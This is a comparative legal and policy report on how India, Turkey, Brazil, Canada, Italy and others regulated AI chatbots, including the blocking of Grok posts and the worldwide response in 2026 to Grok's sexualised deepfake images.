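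Start-ups protested that the advisory would hold back AI development in India. On 15 March MeitY replaced it with a version that dropped the permission requirement, as AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024) reported. Mondaq's *AI in the Spotlight* says the ministry sent the new version to eight large platforms: Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Google (with YouTube), Twitter, Snap, Microsoft and ShareChat. It did not send it to OpenAI, although ChatGPT was the best-known chatbot. The choice makes sense if the ministry was relying on safe harbour, because all eight platforms host or carry other people's content.

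The ministry withdrew the requirement after only two weeks, which Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, treats as a sign of the government's agility. But the ministry could reverse itself so easily because it had never put the requirement into a rule, and in the meantime companies had to guess whether they needed permission to release a product.

### Whether an advisory binds anyone

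Most lawyers and campaigners think MeitY's advisories are not legally binding. IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* describes them as useful evidence of the government's thinking but not binding rules. The Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF), an Indian digital rights group, argues that neither the Act nor the rules give MeitY the power to issue general advisories at all. According to ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour*, platforms could contest an advisory or delay acting on it without consequence.

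The ministry tied both March advisories to the due diligence duties in the 2021 rules, so it could argue that a platform that ignored the advisories had breached those duties and therefore lost its immunity. A court would then have to decide whether the advisories explained an existing duty or created a new one. An instruction to label a model as fallible might count as an explanation, but an instruction to seek government permission could not, because nothing in the rules resembles it.

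A company may follow an advisory even if it doubts that the law requires it to. Google and Meta deal with MeitY on many other matters, and complying with a request for labels is a small burden for them compared with a dispute over safe harbour.

On 30 March 2026 MeitY proposed making its advisories binding. Under draft rule 3(4), as TaxGuru reproduces it, an intermediary "shall comply with and give effect to" any advisory, clarification, guideline or code of practice that the ministry issues. A platform that refused would risk its safe harbour. The proposal is good evidence that advisories were not binding before, since the ministry would otherwise have had little reason to make it.

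The IFF and the Global Network Initiative, which works on free expression and privacy in the technology industry, opposed the draft. GNI argued that it "collapses the distinction between a lawful order and an administrative preference". Platforms would treat every ministry preference as an order and remove lawful speech to protect their immunity. If the rule had existed in March 2024, the permission requirement would probably have bound platforms at once, at least until a court struck it down.

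The ministry took comments on the draft until 14 April and promised not to disclose them, so that people could speak freely (MeitY's *Inviting feedback comments of stakeholders* (2026)). In August the draft was still not in force, and an official said that MeitY might bring in the part on advisories separately, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026).

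### The 2026 rules on synthetic content

MeitY had meanwhile made other demands binding. On 10 February 2026 it amended the 2021 rules to cover "synthetically generated information", effective ten days later. Unlike the rest of the law in this section, these provisions are about AI, but they rest on the Act of 2000 and use the same sanction, the loss of safe harbour.

The definition covers audio, images and video that a computer has created or altered, that seem real, and that depict a person or event. It excludes text, routine editing, ordinary documents and changes that improve accessibility, such as translation.

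A company whose tools can produce synthetic content must take reasonable technical measures to stop users from making certain kinds, including sexual images of children, intimate images of people who have not consented, forged documents, and deceptive depictions of real people or events. The company must clearly label all other synthetic content and, where feasible, embed permanent metadata that identifies the tool. MeitY dropped an earlier draft's requirement that labels cover at least 10 percent of an image. The largest social media platforms must also ask users whether an upload is synthetic and check the answer with technical tools.

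MeitY also shortened the deadlines for all unlawful content, whether or not AI produced it. Freshfields and the ministry's own FAQ, *IT Act & Rules*, give the same figures.

| What the platform must do | Before | Since 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove unlawful content after a court order or government notice | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| Act on complaints about nudity, intimate images, impersonation or morphed images | 24 hours | 2 hours |
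| Act on other complaints that ask for removal | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Resolve general complaints | 15 days | 7 days |

Three hours leaves a lawyer little time to consider whether a notice is justified. The government requires a notice to give reasons and come from an authorised officer, who in the police must rank at least as a deputy inspector general. But as DW points out, a notice can concern content that is illegal under any Indian law, including laws on national security and public order. A platform that doubts a notice loses one user's goodwill if it removes the post but risks its immunity if it keeps it, so most will remove it.

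The amendments also protect platforms that remove content on their own initiative. Otherwise, a platform that used automated filters might have worried that it had lost safe harbour because it was no longer passive.

The rules impose duties on intermediaries that offer tools for creating synthetic content, which assumes that the maker of an image generator can be an intermediary. But Prasada's answer in July, five months later, left that question open. A company that makes only an image generator could therefore argue that the rules do not apply to it, though the same argument would also deny it safe harbour.

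The amendments would not require a label on the Gemini reply about Modi that prompted the 2024 advisory, because the reply was text. If an official or a court considered such an answer unlawful, the three-hour deadline would still apply to any intermediary that hosted it.

### Notices, users and further plans

For most of this period, a user could lose a post without learning which official had objected to it. On 20 October 2026, LiveLaw's *Social Media Users Must Be Given Copy Of Govt Intimation To Intermediary* (2026) reported a Punjab and Haryana High Court ruling that such users must receive a copy of the government's notice. In early December, a MeitY advisory asked platforms to send affected users these notices and state the alleged violation. The advisory's legal force is as uncertain as that of the 2024 demand for permission. Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026)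 reported that it excludes orders under Section 69A, a separate power to block content.

The government may yet narrow safe harbour. In November officials told Business Standard that a platform whose algorithms rank or promote posts was no longer "just a pipeline" and should not have blanket immunity. Only messaging services that do not interfere with messages would keep it. The discussions are at an early stage, and parliament would have to amend the Act. If parliament accepts this reasoning, chatbot providers would have almost no claim to immunity, since generating answers is a more active role than ranking users' posts.

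### Who asks, decides and blocks in Turkey

Turkey's main law on online content is Law No. 5651 of May 2007. Under Article 1, part of its purpose is to fight certain crimes through the companies that supply, host and give access to content (Resmî Gazete's *İnternet Ortamında Yapılan Yayınların Düzenlenmesi ve Bu Yayınlar Yoluyla İşlenen Suçlarla Mücadele* (2007)). The authorities can therefore act against an item without finding or convicting its author, which suits cases where a machine generated the content.

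The grounds for blocking include child sexual exploitation, obscenity, gambling, violations of personal rights and insults to Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the republic. Article 8/A adds broader grounds, including the protection of national security and public order, both of which the authorities have used against Grok.

*Discipline and punish*, from the Polish research centre OSW, explains who can ask for online content to be blocked in Turkey. Individuals and companies can apply to a court if the content violates their rights. Ministries, the president and other authorised bodies can also apply, and about 30 public entities, including the religious affairs directorate and sports federations, have some power over online content. The Ankara chief prosecutor applied for the block in the Grok case of July 2025.

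In Turkey, a criminal judgeship of peace, a single-judge lower court, normally rules on requests to block online content. Under Article 8/A, the head of the telecoms authority, BTK, can order an urgent block at the request of the presidency or a ministry without waiting for a judge, but must submit the order to one within 24 hours.

BTK passes the order on to internet providers and to the platform, which has four hours to comply. Providers can block a whole website, but only X can hide a single post or account on X because connections to it are encrypted. If X refuses, the authorities can slow its traffic and ban companies from advertising on it. Platforms with more than a million daily users in Turkey must have a legal representative there.

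Turkish authorities use these powers heavily. They blocked more than 232,000 websites and domain names in 2025, according to the Freedom of Expression Association (İFÖD), which tracks blocking through its EngelliWeb project. In the first seven months of 2025, Free Web Turkey counted 1,306 blocked items of news, journalism and civil society content under 105 court decisions. Article 8/A was the most common ground, at 38 percent (MLSA's *2025 FreeWebTurkey İnternet Sansürü Raporu*). Each decision covered about twelve items on average, which suggests that judges often rule on batches.

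Turkish judges sometimes reject requests to block websites, according to notes by the Council of Europe (2023), whose member governments supervise how Turkey carries out judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. OSW reports that the authorities publish no figures on removals and often do not disclose the legal basis for a block, so outsiders cannot calculate how often judges refuse.

### The Ankara order of 9 July 2025

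In early July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed Grok's instructions, telling it to give politically incorrect answers if it could support them and to treat mainstream media as potentially biased. Grok then replied to Turkish users with vulgar insults to President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Atatürk and the Prophet Muhammad. Elsewhere it praised Adolf Hitler.

The Ankara chief prosecutor opened a case without waiting for a complaint and applied for an "access ban". On 9 July the prosecutor's office announced that the court had agreed and that BTK would enforce the order. The statement did not specify what the ban covered. bianet, which quoted it, reported a nationwide ban, and other outlets also took it to mean the whole chatbot. Gülen (2025), in *Türkiye blocks Grok nationwide over alleged insults*, called it the country's first ban on an AI tool.

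The Ankara 7th Criminal Judgeship of Peace blocked about 50 posts from Grok's account on X, on grounds of national security and public order. Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* reported the same day that the court had blocked only "some content". It also cited the transport and infrastructure minister, Abdulkadir Uraloğlu, as saying that Turkey had not imposed a total ban but would if necessary, and that officials would talk to X.

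In September, however, bianet reported two rulings in July, a ban on Grok that nobody carried out and a separate order against the 50 posts. The minister's statement is more consistent with an order against the posts alone, and no court document for a full ban appears to have become public. Grok stayed available in Turkey in either case.

X removed some of the 50 posts and hid the others from users in Turkey. xAI reversed the change to its filters and said it had acted to stop hate speech before Grok posted it. The reversal affected users everywhere and was probably a response to worldwide criticism, since the Turkish order covered only the listed posts.

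Turkish courts had already blocked four of Grok's posts in February 2025, so claims that the July censorship was the first time anyone had censored Grok were also wrong. Journalists did not yet know about the February blocks.

### The account order and the later blocks

On 11 September 2025, İFÖD reported that a court had ordered a block on Grok's entire X account, again under Article 8/A. Nobody outside the authorities seemed to know which court had issued the order. *Turkey blocks access to Grok's X account* (Nazli, 2025) noted that Grok's account posted that it had learned of the ruling from EngelliWeb.

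The authorities sent the order to block Grok's X account to internet providers, according to Turkish Minute's *Turkey blocks access to Grok's X account, citing national security*. Providers could not block an individual account, and X did not hide it. If enforced, the order would have stopped people in Turkey from tagging Grok under a post to get a public reply, but it would not have affected the Grok chatbot built into X.

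Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks at least 12 Grok posts on national security grounds*, citing an analysis by the press freedom monitor Expression Interrupted, reported that the order to block Grok's account was still unenforced in 2026. X has hidden accounts in Turkey before. In April 2025 it obeyed a court order to block the account of Ekrem İmamoğlu, the jailed mayor of Istanbul, but said it would challenge the ruling. It is unclear why X treated Grok's account differently. The company may have been less willing to block its own product, or the authorities may not have pressed for enforcement once the offensive posts were gone.

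Courts continued to block individual posts, and the subject changed from insults to claims about people in power.

| Date | What the court ordered blocked | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 4 posts | Claims that a deputy minister's relative got a civil service job without the required exam |
| July 2025 | About 50 posts | Insults to Erdoğan, Atatürk and religious values |
| September 2025 | Grok's X account (not enforced) | No subject made public |
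| December 2025 | 3 posts | Claims of stock market manipulation involving a deputy minister |
| March 2026 | 3 posts | Claims about an academic appointment at a state university |
| August 2026 | 2 posts | Claims of fake diplomas at a university linked to the wife of a member of parliament allied with the government |

These are minimum figures, because the monitors can count only the orders they find.

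### Liability and court orders compared

A Turkish order names the posts that X must hide, so the rest of Grok's output stays up. X can also appeal, as it did to the Constitutional Court over other orders in 2025. India's threat to withdraw safe harbour is much less specific. Companies have to decide how much to remove and how cautious to make their chatbots, and they will usually be more cautious than the law requires. Users in India may never know when Gemini has declined a question because Google was worried about MeitY.

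The Turkish approach is therefore easier to scrutinise on paper, but much of that advantage disappears when nobody knows which court issued an order, or when journalists discover blocked posts months later. India's government publishes draft rules for comment, so critics could oppose the proposal on advisories before it took effect. They have had less information about individual takedown notices, which went only to the platforms.

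Blocking removes an existing post, but Grok can write another. Pressure on a company can change what the chatbot says from then on, so it is potentially more powerful than blocking. As in Italy, though, pressure works only on a company with something to lose in the country.

The two systems overlap. India can block content directly under Section 69A, and in January 2026 it threatened X with the loss of safe harbour over Grok's sexualised images. Turkey can slow a platform that disobeys, and Uraloğlu's remark about a total ban put pressure on X that went beyond the court's order.

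### The governments' reasons and their critics

MeitY justifies its 2026 rules by listing the harms of realistic fakes: fraud by impersonation, sexual images of people who never consented, child abuse images, and misinformation that threatens public order. An official told Business Standard that "time is of the essence" in cases of deepfakes and intimate images. This is true for the people pictured and supports the two-hour deadline for such images, but it is a weaker justification for giving platforms only three hours to act on any government notice, including one about political speech.

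Turkey's government says its insult laws protect the dignity of the president's office. Insulting the president can bring up to four years in prison, and officials can reasonably object if a company's chatbot publishes what its users could be tried for writing. The July posts were also crude enough that xAI promised to remove inappropriate ones. Critics answer that Turkey often uses the law against dissent, and that applying it to chatbots extends this abuse.

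This defence does not cover the later blocks. Claims that a deputy minister's relative skipped an exam, or that a university issued fake diplomas, are not insults, and their connection to national security is hard to see. Chatbots do invent accusations, and a false one can ruin a reputation, which would be a reason to ask a judge whether the claim was true. An applicant who relies on national security avoids that question, so a true statement is as easy to block as a false one. The media scholar Ceren Sözeri told the monitors that such restrictions make it harder for the public to hold officials to account.

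Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* treats the July order as a continuation of the country's older censorship of news sites, accounts and platforms. This is accurate about the legal power, but Grok differs from those earlier targets because it draws on material from across the web. Blocking its summary can suppress a claim that also appears in news reports, and its answers can make a story available again after a court has blocked it.

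Faruk Çayır, a lawyer, warned that attempts to stop AI systems from answering on particular subjects could amount to preventive censorship. The warning is worth taking seriously because a person in Turkey who cannot open a blocked post can ask Grok about the same subject and may get the same claim in new words. Turkish courts can order another block each time, as they have so far, or the government can press xAI to keep Grok off the subject altogether. No such demand has become public in Turkey. India's 2024 advisory came close to one, because the government sought control over which models could answer at all after one gave an unwelcome answer about the prime minister.

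## The Grok image episode of January 2026

In the last days of December 2025, people were using Grok to turn ordinary photos of women and children into sexualised pictures. Complaints followed, six months after a Turkish court had ordered X to hide Grok's insults. Within a month, authorities on five continents had responded.

The episode comes closer than any other to a controlled comparison, because regulators faced the same product and the same harm in the same weeks. The earlier cases differ in product, year and complaint, so it is hard to tell how much of each result came from the law. *X's Grok deepfake controversy exposes fragmented global online safety enforcement* (Figueiredo, Santiago and Brandstätter, 2026) called the episode a global stress test for online safety laws. The comparison is still imperfect, because officials were watching one another and X changed Grok worldwide as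 well as in particular countries.

### Grok's image tool and the first complaints

People can use Grok as a chatbot inside X, through a separate website and app, or by tagging the @Grok account under a post. Anyone can see @Grok's replies in a public thread. Images from the other two versions stay private unless the user posts them or shares a link.

The fullest chronology comes from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). Grok became able to create images in August 2024, and @Grok became able to edit them in about April 2025. In July 2025 xAI introduced a new model, Grok Imagine, which was better at preserving the face in the original photo. On 23 and 24 December the companies added a button to pictures on X, including other people's, that led straight to the editing tool.

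Isolated complaints about Grok undressing women went back to May 2025, but they multiplied after the button appeared. X and xAI told the Canadian commissioner that they learned of the problem on 28 December. @Grok posted an apology for a sexualised image of two young girls the same day, so 28 December is a reasonable starting date for comparing how quickly the authorities acted.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children. The Canadian commissioner did not endorse any total but noted that the companies had not denied that such images were on their platforms.

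### India's notice

India's IT ministry, MeitY, sent X a notice on 2 January. According to LiveLaw's *Union Govt Writes To X Corp Over Alleged Misuse Of 'Grok' AI* (2026), the ministry told X to remove unlawful images without delay, act against the accounts behind them and review how Grok processed prompts and images. X had 72 hours to report what it had done. The ministry warned that if X did not comply, it could lose safe harbour and its officers could be prosecuted under laws on obscenity and child protection.

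The demand for a technical review went further than an ordinary takedown notice. But the notice treated X as an intermediary throughout, so it did not settle whether a company can claim immunity for pictures its own chatbot produces.

X asked for two more days and replied on 7 January. *India Cautiously Locks Horns with X Over Grok ‘Undressing’ Controversy* (Sinha, 2026) describes a long reply that listed X's policies but, in officials' view, contained too little about what X had removed, whom it had punished and what safeguards it planned. By 11 January officials said that X had "accepted its mistake" and promised to follow Indian law. Government sources said X had blocked about 3,500 items and deleted more than 600 accounts.

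Those figures describe a clean-up and don't show whether Grok could still make such images. They also come only from the government, which had an interest in showing that its notice had worked.

Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology opened an investigation into X* lists the notice as the only formal step in the Indian case. MeitY's rules on synthetic content followed in February, but the ministry had started work on them before the Grok complaints. Sinha thought the ministry's tone was milder than in earlier disputes, when it had once sent law enforcement officers to deliver notices. Sinha linked the change to the risk of confronting an American company whose owner has political connections in Washington.

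### Three blocks in South-East Asia

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia on 11 January. They were the first countries to block it, according to *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026). Turkey's orders had covered only posts and an account. Indonesia cited its anti-pornography laws, and its officials summoned X's executives.

Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, had begun by warning users, citing Section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998, which makes it an offence to send obscene or grossly offensive content over a network. It described the block as "a preventive and proportionate measure" that would last until X and xAI had effective safeguards (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026, *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy*). On 13 January the Malaysian authorities said they would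 also take legal action against both companies for failing to act on earlier notices.

The Philippines announced a ban on 15 January, relying on its laws against child pornography and cybercrime. It lifted the ban on 21 January, after xAI pledged to remove the image-manipulation tools. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, citing X's new safety measures, and Indonesia did so on 1 February.

The three governments could block a foreign service without its cooperation, which Italy's Garante could not do to DeepSeek's website. But it is unclear how much abuse the blocks prevented. The Canadian commissioner found that most of the concerns involved @Grok on X, and the three governments did not block X.

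A national block also restricts only users inside the country, who in many cases are not the ones making the images. It stops someone in Kuala Lumpur from using Grok, but someone in London can still alter a photo of a Malaysian woman and post it where her friends will see it. Protecting her requires a change to Grok everywhere, or at least the removal of the image from X. The blocks were therefore more useful for putting pressure on X and xAI than for protecting victims directly.

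### Brazil's joint action

Brazil took longer and used more laws at once. The consumer group Idec asked the federal government on 12 January to suspend Grok, and federal deputy Erika Hilton asked prosecutors and the data protection authority (ANPD) to act. The ANPD had already been testing Grok repeatedly when it received a complaint on 14 January.

On 20 January three bodies issued a joint recommendation to X's Brazilian subsidiary: the federal prosecutors (MPF), the national consumer secretariat (Senacon) and the ANPD. The text by MPF, Senacon and ANPD combines several legal arguments:

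- Under data protection law, Grok edited photos of people without checking whether they had agreed, how old they were or whether the purpose was legitimate.
- Under the Consumer Code, a service that allows such manipulation is unsafe. X may also have advertised misleadingly, because its own terms forbid images that it was letting people make.
- Under the Child and Adolescent Statute, companies as well as families and the state must protect children from exploitation.
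- Under the Marco Civil, the general internet law, X's immunity for other people's content probably did not apply, because X was a co-author of the images.

If a court rejected the last argument, the three bodies could fall back on a recent ruling by Brazil's Supreme Court. The court held that platforms must prevent the mass circulation of content involving especially serious crimes, including those against women and children, and can be liable for a systematic failure to do so without a prior court order.

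The authorities wanted X to immediately stop Grok from making the images, in every version and on every subscription plan. They gave X 30 days to set up procedures for finding and deleting existing images, though some press reports mistakenly applied that deadline to both demands. They also wanted X to suspend offending accounts, report monthly, give victims a working complaints channel and write an impact assessment. X had until 27 January to say whether it accepted.

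X conceded that Grok had vulnerabilities. But it argued that X Brasil, X Corp and xAI were separate companies and that @Grok was a user like any other, as Dias (2026) reported in *X Tried to Sidestep Brazil's Inquiry on AI Deepfakes*. X said it had deleted thousands of posts, according to Firstpost.

On 11 February the authorities found that X had supplied no evidence or technical documents to show that its measures worked, and their own preliminary tests indicated that Grok was still producing the images. According to Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Authority, Federal Public Prosecutor's Office, and National Consumer Secretariat*, the ANPD and Senacon turned the main recommendation into an order and gave X five working days to document its compliance. The prosecutors required monthly figures on removals and suspended accounts. All three kept their investigations open and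 warned of fines and court action.

The ANPD was firmer here than in 2024, when it let X prove compliance with an order on minors' data through a signed declaration. This time it could contradict the company's account within weeks because it ran its own tests, which are easier to do on an image tool than on a training set.

### Japan, Canada and Italy

Japan was the only one of these countries to turn to a law written for AI, and that law gave the government the least power. The Cabinet Office summoned X's Japanese subsidiary on 9 January, asked for improvements and handed over written questions. A week later X had not replied. The minister responsible, Kimi Onoda, mentioned possible guidance under the AI Promotion Act of 2025, but the act contains no penalties.

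Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, opened investigations into X Corp and xAI on 15 January under the federal privacy law, PIPEDA. His findings, published on 11 June, contain the most detailed public reasoning on the case. He held that an image of a recognisable person is that person's personal information even if it is fake. Sexual images are sensitive, so the companies needed express consent from the people in them. The companies admitted that they had no process for obtaining it.

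The commissioner also criticised how the companies had assessed the risk. X did not update its impact assessment for Grok's older image model to cover Grok Imagine until March 2026. xAI had assessed Grok in general without considering @Grok separately, although only @Grok automatically published its images to a whole thread. xAI rated the occasional production of sexualised deepfakes a "low" risk. X must also file annual risk reports in the EU, and Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of the three so far had assessed Grok.

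Dufresne recommended that the companies suspend Grok Imagine until they could prove that its safeguards worked. They refused, saying a suspension was not warranted. They accepted the other recommendations, including yearly audits by an outside firm, and promised quarterly reports with statistics. The commissioner therefore recorded the case as well-founded but not resolved. Several of the changes are due within six months of the report, around 11 December 2026.

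The companies could refuse because the commissioner can only make recommendations. When the findings came out, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada called for powers to issue orders and impose fines.

Italy's Garante, which had halted Replika and ChatGPT in 2023, issued only a warning that using AI to "undress" real people without their consent could seriously violate privacy law or be a crime, according to a Reuters round-up in The Herald, *Elon Musk’s Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026). Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop, the Irish DPC leads oversight of X's use of data, which probably explains much of the Garante's restraint. The DPC opened an inquiry in February. The Garante could have tried to use its emergency power under Article 66, but apparently did not.

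The same round-up lists no action by South Korea up to 4 February. That is weak evidence that South Korea took none, because the list also leaves out Ireland, where police were already looking into about 200 reports of Grok images in mid-January.

### Whether X or its users made the images

X and xAI defended themselves in Canada much as they did in Brazil, saying that the user who writes the prompt decides what Grok makes and is mainly responsible for it. Ireland's communications minister, Patrick O'Donovan, broke with his government colleagues and also said that responsibility lay with users. The argument has some force, since people would not normally blame the maker of photo-editing software for a picture that a customer had doctored.

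The comparison with software fails on several points. Grok runs on the companies' own computers, so they process every photo and can refuse any request. The Canadian commissioner relied on this point and on the companies' privacy policies, which said that they collect users' prompts and images to provide their services. The comparison is even weaker for @Grok, because xAI operates the account that published the result. It is more plausible for the separate app, where the user chooses whether to share an image, but the company still generates it.

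Brazil's "co-author" theory best captures the shared responsibility of user and provider, because it does not excuse the user. If a court accepted it, every provider that generates images on request would share responsibility for them, whether or not it ran a social network. India's approach avoids the question of whether providers share responsibility for the images, but it works only against companies that need safe harbour for their other services.

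### The measures compared

| Country | Law | First main measure | Days after 28 December | What X or xAI did there | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Information technology law | Notice, 2 January | 5 | Blocked about 3,500 items and deleted over 600 accounts, according to government sources | No later formal step known |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act | Request for improvements, 9 January | 12 | No local change known | Outcome unclear |
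| Indonesia | Anti-pornography law | Block, 10 January | 13 | No separate local change known | Access restored 1 February |
| Malaysia | Communications law | Block, 11 January | 14 | Added safety measures | Access restored 23 January; outcome of legal action unclear |
| Philippines | Child pornography and cybercrime laws | Block, 15 January | 18 | Pledged to remove image-manipulation tools | Access restored 21 January |
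| Canada | Privacy law | Investigation, 15 January | 18 | Removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada; promised audits and quarterly reports | Unresolved in June; monitoring continues |
| Brazil | Data protection, consumer, child protection and internet law | Joint recommendation, 20 January | 23 | Said it had deleted thousands of posts | Orders issued in February; final outcome unclear |
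| Italy | Data protection law | Warning, January | Not clear | No local change known | Irish inquiry opened in February |

Countries were able to act quickly under different kinds of law. India used platform liability, and Indonesia used a ban on pornography. The countries that moved within two weeks did so through a ministry or regulator that could act before completing an investigation. Canada had to investigate first, and Brazil spent time coordinating three bodies.

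### What X changed worldwide

The most important changes to Grok applied everywhere. On 8 January xAI stopped @Grok from making sexualised images of identifiable people and limited its image functions to paying subscribers. On 14 January it extended the ban on such images to the chatbot inside X and to the separate website and app. According to SpaceDaily's *Fury over Grok sexualized images despite new restrictions* (2026), X also said it would "geoblock" images of people in "bikinis, underwear, and similar attire" where they were illegal.

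India's notice was the only formal measure in the table that came before 8 January, but X was also under pressure elsewhere. French prosecutors confirmed on 2 January that they were investigating. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself. On 8 January, the European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents on Grok until the end of the year.

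Between the two sets of changes, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok and Ofcom opened a formal investigation. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue or £18 million and can ask a court to have internet providers block the service (Euronews, 2026). California's attorney general announced an investigation on 14 January. Any of these actions could have contributed to the second set of changes, and the dates alone don't show which mattered most. Ofcom's investigation probably mattered a lot because it could lead to both a large fine and a block.

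Canada, the Philippines and Brazil acted after X had announced its second set of changes, so their formal measures cannot have caused those changes. The Philippines lifted its ban in return for a pledge that may have added little to what xAI had already announced for every country. Malaysia may also have accepted the worldwide changes as the safeguards it was waiting for.

National law mattered more directly for the geoblock, because X based it on what was illegal locally. A country with a clear ban could benefit even if its regulator did nothing. But X did not name the countries where the geoblock applied, so X decided which countries' laws were clear enough.

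AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit that sampled Grok's images, provides the best evidence that the changes had some effect. Over half of the images it collected between 25 December and 1 January showed people in minimal clothing, compared with close to 10 percent on 13 and 14 January. Most of the fall therefore came before the second set of changes, which suggests that the restrictions of 8 January helped, although the trend for such images may also have been fading. The measure is rough because it counts invented people and people who had agreed, as well as victims. X told the Canadian commissioner that its measures had roughly halved Grok's violations involving unwanted sexual content, but did not give the original number.

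Individual countries obtained measures that the worldwide changes did not include. India got posts and accounts removed, Brazil demanded proof and monthly figures, and Canada secured promises of outside audits. These measures could show whether the safeguards work, provided X supplies the data and the authorities publish enough of it for others to check.

### After the blocks ended

Grok's safeguards were still incomplete months later. In June, *Wired* found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, while guides to evading the restrictions circulated openly, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). By then Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines had all restored access, and none appears to have blocked Grok again. A government that lifts a block because of a company's promise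 needs a way to test whether the company keeps it, such as the trials Brazil ran on the tool.

Legal pressure on the companies has still grown. Clubic reported that SpaceX, which became the parent of X and xAI in February, estimated the legal risks linked to Grok at more than €460 million in its stock market listing documents. French police searched X's Paris office on 3 February, and Elon Musk did not attend when prosecutors summoned him in April. On 23 November, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX under their consumer protection laws, as Folha de S.Paulo's *Oregon e Virgínia processam SpaceX por imagens sexualizadas geradas por IA* (2026) reported. The company responded that users had broken its terms of service.

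The European Commission opened a formal investigation of X on 26 January and had not announced a result by 3 December. Vergnolle sees the case as a test of whether the EU can enforce its platform law at all, because there is little dispute that child abuse images are illegal.

Brazil has widened its checks beyond X. The ANPD is monitoring how AI services, apps and app stores carry out a 2026 decree on intimate images shared without consent. In late November, as reports of child sexual exploitation rose, it was examining AI platforms' safeguards with the Justice Ministry and the Federal Police, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Brasil cobra plataformas para barrar criação de imagens de violência sexual infantil* (2026).

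## How fast regulators acted and what companies changed

This section compares the cases using three intervals. The time to act runs from the trigger, the event that brought the problem to light, to the first measure, a formal step that restricts a service or asks or requires its provider to change it. The time to change runs from the first measure to a change in the product or, if the service went offline, to its return. The time to a lasting decision runs from the first measure to a final ruling that has survived any appeal.

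The counts below start from the event that prompted each authority to act, which makes regulators look faster than counting from launch would. The Garante, for example, acted 10 days after the ChatGPT bug of 20 March 2023, but 120 days after ChatGPT's launch, when all four problems in its order began.

### Two worked examples

The Garante issued its order against ChatGPT on 30 March 2023, and the service returned 29 days later, on 28 April. The Garante issued its fine decision on 2 November 2024, 583 days after the order. The fine was annulled on 18 March 2026, 1,084 days after the order.

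Almost half of that time, 501 days, passed after the Garante's decision. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) had planned to rule in December 2025 but postponed its ruling by three months to hear oral argument. Because the annulment removed the fine, the case has no lasting decision.

In Brazil, Meta's new policy took effect on 26 June 2024, and the ANPD suspended training six days later, on 2 July. It lifted the suspension on 30 August, after 59 days of negotiation, but in 2025 it had still not ruled on the legal basis.

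OpenAI settled in half the time Meta took, perhaps because the Italian order did more damage to its business each day. ChatGPT was offline in Italy, while Facebook and Instagram kept running in Brazil and Meta lost only the training data. But a company whose app is offline doesn't always act quickly. Luka waited 57 days before it first asked the Garante to lift the order against Replika, and the app was shut out of Italy for 140 days.

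### The main cases compared

| Case | Legal route | Days to act | Days to change | Lasting decision | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, Italy | Data protection | Not clear | 140 | Fine after 798 days; appeal apparently pending | Ban, then conditions and a fine |
| ChatGPT, Italy | Data protection | 10 | 29 | Fine after 583 days, annulled after 1,084 | Ban, then conditions and a fine |
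| ChatGPT leak, South Korea | Data protection | 129 | No change ordered | Fine on day one; no appeal known | Small fine, recommendations |
| Meta's AI training, Brazil | Data protection | 6 | 59 | None by 2025 | Suspension, then notice and an opt-out |
| DeepSeek, Italy | Data protection | 2, from the Garante's first letter | No visible change to the website | Order still in force a year later | Ban |
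| DeepSeek, South Korea | Data protection | 31, from launch | 30 to the training opt-out; 72 to the app's return | Case closed after 285 days; no appeal known | Downloads suspended, then corrections |
| DeepSeek, Italy | Consumer | 258, from the AGCM's first letter | 22 or fewer | Commitments binding from day one | Warnings and Italian terms |
| Chatbots on WhatsApp, Italy | Competition | 68 | 24 or fewer | None; the Commission took over | Continued access |
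| Chatbots on WhatsApp, Brazil | Competition | 89 | 4 to Meta's report of new terms; a court then suspended the order until March | None | Continued access, later without a fee |
| Chatbots on WhatsApp, EEA | Competition | 237 | 34 to ChatGPT's return | None; appeal pending | Free access |
| Grok's insults, Turkey | Online content | A few days | Not clear | No appeal known | About 50 posts blocked |
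| Grok's images, India | Online content | 5 | 9 or fewer | None | Notice; posts and accounts removed |
| Grok's images, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines | Online content | 13, 14 and 18 | Blocks lifted after 22, 12 and 6 | None | Temporary blocks |

Regulators acted fastest under online-content law and through urgent data protection orders, because officials needed only a quick check of the service that anyone with an internet connection could make. Competition authorities needed two to eight months because they had to show that Meta was probably dominant and that waiting would do lasting harm.

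The AGCM was slowest against DeepSeek, mostly because it waited for a reply it never received and then let the company revise its offer. Regulators can apply consumer law faster, as when Brazil's consumer secretariat joined the Grok recommendation 23 days after the images came to light.

Most of the measures that lasted were ones the companies accepted and so had no reason to challenge. The only final fine in the table with no known challenge is South Korea's, which at $2,829 was hardly worth contesting.

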